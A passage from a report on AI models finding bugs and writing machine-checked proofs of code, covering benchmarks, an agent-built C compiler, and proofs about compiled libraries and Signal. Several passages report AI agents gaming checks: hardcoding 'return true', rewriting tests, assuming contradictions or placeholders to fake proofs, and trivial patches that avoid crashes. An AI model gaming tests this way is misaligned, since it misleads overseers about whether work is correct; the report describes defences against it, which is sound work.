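The researchers collected 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in four established programs: the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression tools zstd and Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it stood before each repair. To get credit, the model had to submit an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions behaved differently, so the grading was itself a differential test. The researchers ran each method three times per bug, both with the broken rule withheld and with the rule supplied.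 Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS*, reports the results:

| Method | Bugs found, rule withheld | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs, in which the model argues that the code is right | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, in which a tool analyzes whole classes of inputs at once | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

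The two simplest methods did best, and both consist largely of careful reading. Just as important, the columns show that the model found essentially every bug when it was given the rule and about half when it wasn't. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the code was supposed to do, which a written specification would state.

Newer models are better at finding bugs through code review. Without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate work, the team found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, a Linux component that checks programs before the kernel runs them, and Caliptra.

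The detection rates somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in ordinary code review. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run with no penalty for wrong guesses, but in ordinary review somebody has to investigate every false alarm.

Fuzzing's poor score also reflects the choice of bugs. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer with a model-based bug finder on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the model-based system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. Only about a quarter of the reported bugs were the same, although dedicated experiments put the potential overlap nearer 60%. Even at 60%, dropping either tool would leave many vulnerabilities undiscovered.

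### Models as code reviewers

A reviewer has to recognize correct code as well as find faults, because a model that flags everything catches every fault but is useless as a reviewer. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test of several openly available models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All of them reliably flagged the faulty code, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also called the repaired code vulnerable in every run and invented reasons. Only GPT-OSS-120b and, to a limited extent, Qwen3-32B recognized the repair. Fort, who argues that small models can find the same bugs as Anthropic's, takes the result as evidence that the system for testing and sorting a model's findings matters most.

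Stronger models with such a system around them do much better. CyberScoop reports that security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had reported. They confirmed over 90% as real and over 62% as high or critical severity. These figures measure how often the model's reports were right, but not how many flaws it missed. Anthropic said the bottleneck was how quickly people could sort the reports and design and deploy fixes.

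Keles, who builds testing tools, saw the same problem while filing more than 500 bug reports in a month. He sorted as many as he could by hand, but wondered how important some of the bugs could be if billions of people had never run into them. Reviewing code before it enters a product reduces this burden, because the code's author is still working on it. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes how the database company Materialize has had coding agents look for bugs in proposed changes since February.

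### A C compiler built against tests

The 100,000-line C compiler that de Moura criticized shows how far agents can get when tests are almost their only guide. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it without supervision. He put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because he reasoned that a faulty test would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

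Each agent could take a different failing test from a test suite, but when they worked on compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this with differential testing against GCC, a compiler that has been in use for decades. His system compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was among the files compiled with the new compiler, and the system could narrow the search by compiling more of them with GCC. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for those too.

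The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had worked towards passing tests throughout, so this result doesn't measure performance on unseen problems. A kernel that starts and runs also exercises only some of its code. Carlini reports that the compiler can't build every project and that, even with all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC with all optimizations off. Its code for one early stage of starting Linux was over 60 kilobytes, exceeding the 32-kilobyte limit, so it calls GCC for that stage.

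Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the source code. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed but thought several design choices looked aimed at passing tests, where a human programmer would have built something more general. This fits de Moura's complaint about fixed values. Carlini himself, who used to break into software professionally to test its security, wrote that he was uneasy about programmers deploying code they had never verified themselves.

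### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. Three people founded the team in July 2025, and its rules forbid people to write or review code. People write specifications and test scenarios, and agents do the rest. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room for improvement.

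Ordinary tests failed early on, because agents discovered that `return true` passes a narrow test. A function that decides whether someone may open a file, for example, passes every test of permitted access if it always answers yes. Agents could also rewrite a test to match their code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe from start to finish how a customer would use the product, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model judges how each run through a scenario went, and the team calculates

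satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

The team built working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The imitations also let agents test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

ImpossibleBench and SpecBench provide good evidence for keeping the scenarios apart from the code, but doing so doesn't make the judge independent. An objection in the Stanford essay is that models both write the code and decide whether it works, so the model that judges the code may overlook the same fault as the model that wrote it. An imitation of Okta can also be wrong, and software that passes against it could fail against the real service.

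An average is also a strange target for security software. If 990 of 1,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 99%, but the other ten might include a way for an attacker to get in, and one is enough. McCarthy's account gives no figures for defects or security incidents in the finished software, so readers can't tell how well satisfaction scores predict either.

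## Proving that code meets a formal specification

Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every input that the precondition allows. The proof for `drop_repeated` took only two sentences, because the code almost repeats its postcondition. Most programs have loops that repeatedly change variables, and a proof about a loop needs a property that stays true from one iteration to the next.

### A proof about a loop

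This function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def maximum(values):
    best = values[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(values):
        if values[i] > best:
            best = values[i]
        i = i + 1
    return best
```

The code takes the first element as the best so far, then replaces it with any later element that is larger. For [3, 7, 5], `best` starts at 3, becomes 7 and stays 7.

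Let n be the length of the list. The precondition is that `values` is a list of integers and n ≥ 1. The postcondition has two parts:

- best ≥ values[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1
- best = values[k] for some k from 0 to n − 1

A function that returned 1,000 for [3, 7, 5] would meet the specification if the second part were missing, and so would one that always returned the first element if the first part were missing.

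The number of passes through the loop depends on the list, so a proof can't go through them one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that `best` is the maximum of the first i elements:

- 1 ≤ i ≤ n
- best ≥ values[k] for every k from 0 to i − 1
- best = values[k] for some k from 0 to i − 1

Before the loop starts, i is 1 and `best` is values[0]. The only k to consider is 0, and values[0] equals itself, so the invariant holds. This step needs the precondition, because an empty list has no values[0].

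Now suppose the invariant holds at the start of some pass. The loop is still running, so `i < n` and `values[i]` exists. If `values[i]` is greater than `best`, the code sets `best` to `values[i]`. The old `best` was at least as large as every earlier element, so the new one is the maximum of the first `i + 1` elements. Otherwise, `best` stays the same and is still the maximum with `values[i]` included. The code then adds 1 to `i`, which can't take it past `n` because `i` was less than `n`. The invariant therefore holds again at the end of the pass.

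The loop ends when i < n is false. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i must then equal n, and replacing i with n turns the rest of the invariant into the postcondition. The loop must end because n − i falls by one on each pass and never goes below zero, so the proof establishes total correctness.

Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Without the third line, the invariant would still be true and the program would still be correct, but the proof would fail at the end because nothing would establish that `best` is in the list.

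### Solvers and proof checkers

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, automate most of this argument. The author writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant next to the code. In Dafny, the loop in `maximum` begins like this, with `|values|` for the length of the list and `==>` for "implies":

```
while i < |values|
  invariant 1 <= i <= |values|
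  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> values[k] <= best
  invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && values[k] == best
```

The verifier turns each step of the proof into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the middle step, the solver looks for a list, an i and a `best` that satisfy the invariant before a pass and violate it afterwards. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the step holds, and nobody has to write out the two cases. The solver may run out of time on harder formulas. The author then adds hints, such as an intermediate fact to prove first.

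Solvers are fast and predictable on simple logic. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon's cloud business runs a solver a billion times a day as part of the security controls for its S3 storage service.

In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the author writes an explicit proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. For example, one tactic splits an argument into cases, and another starts a proof by induction. The tactics build a complete proof, and a proof checker called the kernel verifies each step. These systems can handle almost any mathematics, but the author has to supply much more of the argument.

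In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved in Lean that a short Rust function correctly reverses the digits of a number. The function repeatedly moves the last digit of one number to the end of another, so 123 passes through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The model used the invariant that both numbers are non-negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer. It found this invariant and completed the proof in about two minutes, but the proof added about 150 lines of Lean for a function with one small loop.

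In return, a Lean proof requires trusting less software. A Dafny or Verus result holds only if the solver is right, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that Z3, a widely used solver, is a massive system with a history of bugs. De Moura says a suitable kernel needs a few thousand lines, small enough to audit completely, and programmers can write independent versions as a cross-check. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, as Serbanuta and colleagues note, whereas rechecking a Verus result requires Verus.

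In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura, who also co-created Z3, raises two further objections to solvers. He argues that proofs that rely on them often break when the solver changes or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning, and that solvers return only a pass or fail, which gives a model nothing to learn from. The second objection seems overstated, because Dafny at least reports which condition it couldn't prove, and until recently models did much better in Dafny than in Lean.

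### Why no algorithm can check every program

Solvers fail to prove some true formulas, and no amount of engineering could eliminate all such failures. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops forever", so either answer would be wrong.

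Deciding whether a program is correct is at least as hard as deciding whether it stops. For any program P, we can write a function that first runs P and then returns the maximum of its input list. This function is totally correct exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that decided total correctness for every program would also decide whether P stops. Deciding partial correctness is no easier, because a function that runs P and then returns a wrong answer is partially correct exactly when P never stops.

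Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, including those designed to defeat it. A model that writes code and proof together has to find only one program that meets the specification, and it can choose one that is easy to prove correct. The proof checker has a simpler job, which is to confirm each step of a finite proof. The model may still fail to find a proof, but that doesn't mean the code is wrong.

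Agents can prove more specifications when they are free to choose the program. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, each attempted once with reference code and once without. In five cases, an agent without the reference code wrote a simpler algorithm and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents proved 201 when they had to use the reference algorithms.

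The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues requested particular algorithms, models sometimes proved a more basic version that met the same postcondition.

### Generate, check, read the error, repair

Models rarely get a difficult proof right in one attempt. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop that most systems now use in some form. The model receives a formal specification with gaps where the code and proof belong, and fills them in. A script looks for attempts to skip the proof, and then the verifier checks the file. If either check fails, the model receives its last attempt and the error messages, and tries again. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

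Suppose a model writes `maximum` in Dafny but leaves out the last line of the invariant. Dafny reports that it can't prove the second part of the postcondition. The message doesn't mention the invariant, so the model has to work out that the invariant must also include the fact that `best` is in the list. Adding that line lets Dafny complete the proof without changing the code that runs.

Strong models complete many more proofs when they can use error messages to repair failed attempts. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with specifications and proofs for Verus. Given the code and specification for 200 of these problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 20.5% with ten independent tries at each proof and on 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair. Weaker models gain less. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled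 its Dafny success rate over 15 rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three and would have done as well with fresh attempts.

Many proofs need more than ten calls to the model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean tasks with a tool for searching Lean's library of existing theorems. The model solved 60.3% of the tasks within 10 calls and 95.0% within 50. On a subset of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, it solved 20 within 20 calls and 42 within 30. The thesis suggests that the model sometimes sticks with its first strategy for many calls before trying a better one.

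### Why invented steps do no harm

Language models sometimes cite theorems that don't exist or assert that one line follows from another when it doesn't. In a legal brief or an ordinary program, a person has to catch these errors. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that they don't matter in a proof, because the proof checker will reject an invalid step and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann concludes that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models.

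De Moura makes the same argument in terms of trust. In his view, only the kernel has to be right, and the model, the tactics and any human guidance can be unreliable. The proof of a correct theorem is just as good if an adversary tampered with the model that produced it. He therefore wants the verifier to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the model.

The argument matters because people used to have to write these proofs by hand. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in Isabelle, another proof assistant. That is about half a person-day per line of code, and for most software the bugs would cost less than the proof.

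De Moura's example of the change is zlib, a widely used compression library. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs under a gigabyte. The size limit came from how Claude constructed the proof. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, but the rewritten code also had to pass the library's existing tests.

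The argument works only if the model can't switch off the checking. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny has an `assume` command that accepts a statement without proof. These are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a model that assumes a contradiction can "prove" anything, and Zhao and colleagues caught models doing this. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that writes Lean proofs and checks them more strictly. A separate program confirms that the model hasn't changed the theorem, rejects placeholders and any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and then runs the proof through the kernel again.

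Proof checkers also don't catch mistakes in definitions. Galois' account describes using Claude Code to formalize a 2009 research paper in Lean, where more than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, not theorems. Occasionally Claude misunderstood a concept and wrote a definition that was wrong but caused no error. It then recorded the misunderstanding in comments and relied on them later. These mistakes were rare, but untangling them took so long that the author thinks the project would probably have been quicker by hand.

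### Why success differed by language

Bursuc and colleagues introduced the term "vericoding" for when a model generates both code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification. Their benchmark, from September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications across three languages. Models did far better in Dafny than in Lean, but each language had a different set of tasks, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap. *AlgoVeri*, published in February 2026, removes this problem by using the same 77 textbook algorithms, with the same preconditions and postconditions, in all three languages.

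| Success rate | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

Scores on *AlgoVeri* are lower partly because its tasks are harder. Many of its algorithms depend on properties of a whole data structure, such as the balance of a tree, and a change in one place can break those properties. The scores also exclude programs that met the postcondition without using the requested algorithm. Counting those programs would raise Gemini's Dafny score from 40% to 56%.

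Zhao and colleagues categorized Gemini's errors to explain the differences between languages. In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. Programming in Dafny also involves fewer details, because its integers have no maximum size and it manages memory automatically.

Verus checks Rust code as it will run, so a proof also has to deal with Rust's memory rules and limited integer sizes. A binary search, for instance, needs the midpoint between two positions. In Dafny, (lo + hi) / 2 is always safe, but in Rust the sum could exceed the largest integer, so a careful programmer writes lo + (hi − lo) / 2. Verus also adds its own notation to Rust's, and Gemini made syntax and type errors throughout all 15 rounds. Training data also contains relatively little Verus code.

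In Lean, Gemini often cited theorems that weren't in the library. The kernel rejected them, but each one used up a round. Gemini also often failed to apply real theorems correctly. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Lean, because keeping the specifications identical meant writing some in a style that doesn't suit it.

### The benchmarks in late 2026

By November 2026, the low scores in Lean were out of date. The *Eureka* service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a freely downloadable model with no special training for proofs. Ganguly and colleagues report that it solved all 77 *AlgoVeri* tasks in Lean, writing both the program and the proof, at an average cost of about nine cents per task. It solved 86% on the first run and the rest after restarting from saved work. They didn't check whether each program used the requested algorithm, but even without that check, Gemini 3 Flash had solved only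 9% in February.

Progress on *Verina*, a set of 189 Lean tasks, was just as fast. In the *Verina* paper, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 could write correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but proved only 4.9% in one try. Their best result with 64 rounds of revision was 20.1%. *Eureka* proved 188 of the 189 and showed that the remaining one was false as stated, because its specification lacked a necessary precondition.

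GPT-5.5 proved 13.8% of the problems in *VeriContest* in one try. Then in October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic translated the specifications and programs into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every problem. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. On a sample of ten theorems, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort or above, for about 50 cents each, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none.

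These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the new systems had better models, more tools and many more chances to revise. Serbanuta and colleagues separated some of these factors by running Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Opus also proved the corresponding theorems in Lean, so the choice of language no longer made much difference to whether it succeeded. The model may have seen some of the Verus proofs in training, since they had been public since May, but there were no existing Lean proofs of these problems.

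Results in Rocq are also good. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tested an agent called Aria on nearly 4,800 lemmas (smaller theorems that support larger ones) from three existing projects. Aria proved 73–79% of them on the first attempt, depending on the project. To rule out memorized answers, the study included 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and Aria proved them all in under two hours.

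### When the model also writes the specification

In all these late-2026 results, people or earlier benchmarks supplied the specification. *VeriContest* also tests models that start from an ordinary-language description. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and an adequate specification for 57.2%. It got the specification, code and proof all right for only 6.8%, close to the 7.7% obtained by multiplying its separate success rates for the three parts.

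Specifications are difficult partly because they must accept every correct output and reject every wrong one, so leaving out either half of the postcondition for `maximum` would count as a failure. Formal specifications are also much rarer than ordinary code in the text that models learn from. GPT-5.5's success at writing code fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it received the formal specification instead of the description. Xie and colleagues found that models often copied Verus's mathematical integer types, which exist only for specifications and proofs, into code that had to run.

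The repair loop doesn't help much with specifications because a misread request, unlike a wrong proof, doesn't produce an error message. Even if GPT-5.5 had never failed at code or proofs, its overall success rate could not have exceeded its 57.2% on specifications.

Repair helped somewhat in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). A pipeline of seven agents built on the older Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded from start to finish on 7.8% of its attempts at *VeriContest*'s LeetCode problems, compared with 1.9% for a single try by the same model.

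Agents do much better on simple functions. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short Lean tasks, and found that agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the tasks. Their validity is only arguable because the audit also found arguable errors in about half of the benchmark's own specifications.

### Larger programs

Most of these benchmarks consist of single functions, but real software has many parts that depend on each other. *Vero* gave agents 90 minutes for each attempt at a project and counted the project as solved only if the agent proved every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but solved only 27 projects. The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing facts about the whole project.

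Successful agents built a library of shared lemmas and used them in many proofs. Specifications that needed no supporting lemmas passed 83.9% of the time in other agents' runs, compared with 50.6% for those that needed a chain of four or more. Ye and colleagues also found that agents settled on their code early and then kept working on the proofs, although rewriting the code might have made the proofs easier. The models date from mid-2026, and newer ones would probably complete more of the projects.

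Code written for ordinary use also creates proof obligations that textbook algorithms don't. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) had a model write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated them into Lean and generated statements about them. In the translated code, every addition might overflow and every list access might be out of range, so a proof has to rule out each failure. Their system, which had resolved all of *Verina*, proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements when given 30 minutes for each. The method also generates some deliberately false statements, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

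## Proofs about compiled programs in real use

A proof about a Rust or Dafny program applies to its machine code, the numeric instructions a processor runs, only if the compiler translated the program correctly. In autumn 2026, several groups used AI agents to prove facts about machine code directly, mostly for human-written software already in use.

### Why prove facts about machine code?

A C programmer who wants to guard against overflow might write `if (n + 100 < n)`, expecting the sum to wrap round to a negative number if it is too large. But the C standard leaves overflow undefined for signed integers, so a compiler may assume it never happens. Under that assumption the condition is always false, and the compiler may leave the check out of the compiled program.

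Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a deliberate version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker changes the C compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source could spot this, so the attacker makes a second change: whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the result. The attacker compiles this compiler once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler turns clean compiler source into another compromised compiler, and clean login source into a login program that accepts the secret password.

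Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects against a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the login program. A proof that the program's machine code lets people in only with their own password would protect against it, because nobody can prove this of a program that also accepts a secret password.

Accidental compiler bugs are more common than attacks. By 2011, a tool called Csmith, which generates random C programs, had helped its developers find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find a mistranslation. Its developers had proved that its output behaves as the source allows. A verified compiler is therefore the main alternative to proving machine code correct, and agents are making this option easier too. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents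 ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. But a verified C compiler helps only with C, and only if developers switch to it from compilers that produce faster code, such as GCC.

A compiled program also contains supporting code that its programmer didn't write. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program accesses memory beyond the end of a block. The fault was in the Lean runtime, which the proof about zlib didn't cover. A proof about the compiled program would have had to cover the runtime as well.

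Cryptographers have further reasons to work at this level. They often write code directly in assembly, as Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues note in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*. They also want running time to be independent of the secret key, and a compiler can break this independence by adding a branch that isn't in the source. Proving it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the key, whereas an ordinary Hoare triple describes one run.

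Proofs about machine code involve much more detail. In assembly for RISC-V, a processor design with a small, openly published instruction set, the loop from `maximum` might look like this:

```
loop: bge  t0, a1, done   # leave the loop if i >= n
      slli t1, t0, 2      # t1 = 4 * i
      add  t1, a0, t1     # t1 = address of values[i]
      lw   t2, 0(t1)      # t2 = values[i]
      ble  t2, t3, next   # skip a line if values[i] <= best
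      mv   t3, t2         # best = values[i]
next: addi t0, t0, 1      # i = i + 1
      j    loop
```

The invariant is the same as before, but `best` is now the register t3, and the list is a stretch of memory starting at the address in a0. The proof must also show that the program may read this memory, that nothing has overwritten it, and that 4 × i fits in a register.

In return, the meaning of the code is easier to define. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) argues that a formal model of a processor is simpler than one of a source language, and that the same model covers programs from many languages and compilers.

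### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about compiled versions of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had a fuzz test, a short program that passes a block of bytes to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system turns such a test into a theorem:

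1. The system compiles the library and the fuzz test into a single RISC-V program. The compiler adds checks that crash the program if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the C standard leaves undefined.
2. The system combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to produce a theorem in Rocq: for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
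3. Claude tries to prove the theorem, and Rocq's kernel checks the proof.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The system generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

A failed proof attempt can lead Claude to a bug. Suppose a library copies a name from its input into a 64-byte block of memory. To prove the copy safe, Claude has to show that the name is never longer than 64 bytes. If nothing in the program ensures this, Claude can't finish the proof, and the missing condition suggests an input that would crash the program, such as a 65-byte name.

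Patching also lets Claude cheat, because a library patched to return immediately never crashes. The system therefore penalizes patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for audit.

The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), or about 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET, Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) and other coverage put the total at about 180 million lines. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a billion, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines come to only about 143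 million, so 180 million is more plausible.

Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because short inputs run much faster. For a library that Claude patched, the theorem applies to the patched version, so users benefit only after the maintainers accept the patch and users install it.

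### What the fuzz test leaves out

Each theorem covers only what its fuzz test does with the library. Lim and colleagues, some of whom have worked on fuzzing for a decade, illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads it in pieces and closes it. Let cap be the size of the block, pos the position reached so far and len the number of bytes requested. A read is safe if

pos + len ≤ cap

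but the library only makes sure that len ≤ cap. The two conditions are the same for the first read, when pos is 0. If a program opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read ends at byte 80, which is 16 bytes too far. The library's fuzz test reads only once, so the theorem about it is true and Claude could prove it, although the library has a serious bug that any ordinary user could trigger.

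To see how much real fuzz tests leave out, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the fuzz test called 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads and writes a common data format. These percentages probably make the gap look larger than it is, because they count only the functions that the test calls directly. One call to a parser can run a large part of a library, and parsers often receive an attacker's data. But the count also ignores the order of calls, so even a test that calls every function could miss the bug in the example.

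Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with what they call verification harnesses. Each harness treats its input as a list of operations, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", and skips any that break the library's rules, like reading before opening. A proof that holds for every input would then cover every legal sequence of calls. Agents wrote harnesses that use 89.3% of a library's functions on average, and fuzzing with them exposed new bugs even without a proof.

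Proving theorems about these harnesses is harder, and Lim and colleagues have released them as open challenges. The proof can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls, so it needs an invariant that holds after every legal sequence. In the example, the invariant must include pos ≤ cap, which the bug violates.

The theorems also cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs with a fixed amount of memory and all their libraries built in. Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, separately. A bug that Claude removed from the source is gone on those machines too, but the proof doesn't rule out compiler mistakes in the version they run.

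### "Does not crash" and "does what it should"

Proving that a program never crashes is useful because nearly every program should have this property, so nobody has to work out what a particular program is for. Such a proof also rules out the memory errors behind many serious security flaws. But it wouldn't rule out most of the logic bugs in Anthropic's December comparison. A version of `drop_repeated` that always returned an empty list, for example, would never crash.

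Some fuzz tests do check results. A test might compress data, decompress it and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a test never crashes proves that decompression always restores the original data. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format.

The project also produced a new interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Its results matched those of CPython, the standard version of Python, on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. Because the proof already shows that the interpreter follows the description, this comparison mainly tests whether the description matches the Python that people use.

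### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind went further towards showing that code does what it should, using libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent, guided by people, writes a Lean specification of what the code should do. A formal model defines the effect of each instruction on a 64-bit ARM processor, the kind in most phones. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and a gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification.

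The agents proved four security properties of Signal's protocol:

- **Handshake secrecy:** someone who watches two people set up a conversation doesn't learn their shared key.
- **Authentication:** a message that appears to come from a contact really does.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two devices have exchanged new keys.

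If a programming error caused the library to keep old keys that it should delete, every message would still arrive and decrypt correctly, and ordinary tests would pass. But the library would no longer provide forward secrecy, so an attempt to prove that it does would fail.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of proof that are standard in cryptography. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as a box that only the right key can open, and cover all the ways an attacker could intercept, replay or combine messages. Computational proofs treat messages as strings of bits and show that breaking the protocol would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If somebody found a fast solution, the theorem would still be valid but the messages would no longer be safe.

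The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. (DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million" lines of proof.) Reading those 26,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take about three working weeks, which is manageable for a library this important but too long for most software.

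Nasrabadi (2025) had already developed CryptoBap, a framework for verifying cryptographic protocols in ARM and RISC-V machine code. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. However, the proofs don't cover all of that implementation, because the verified program is a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

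### An x86 program and an operating system

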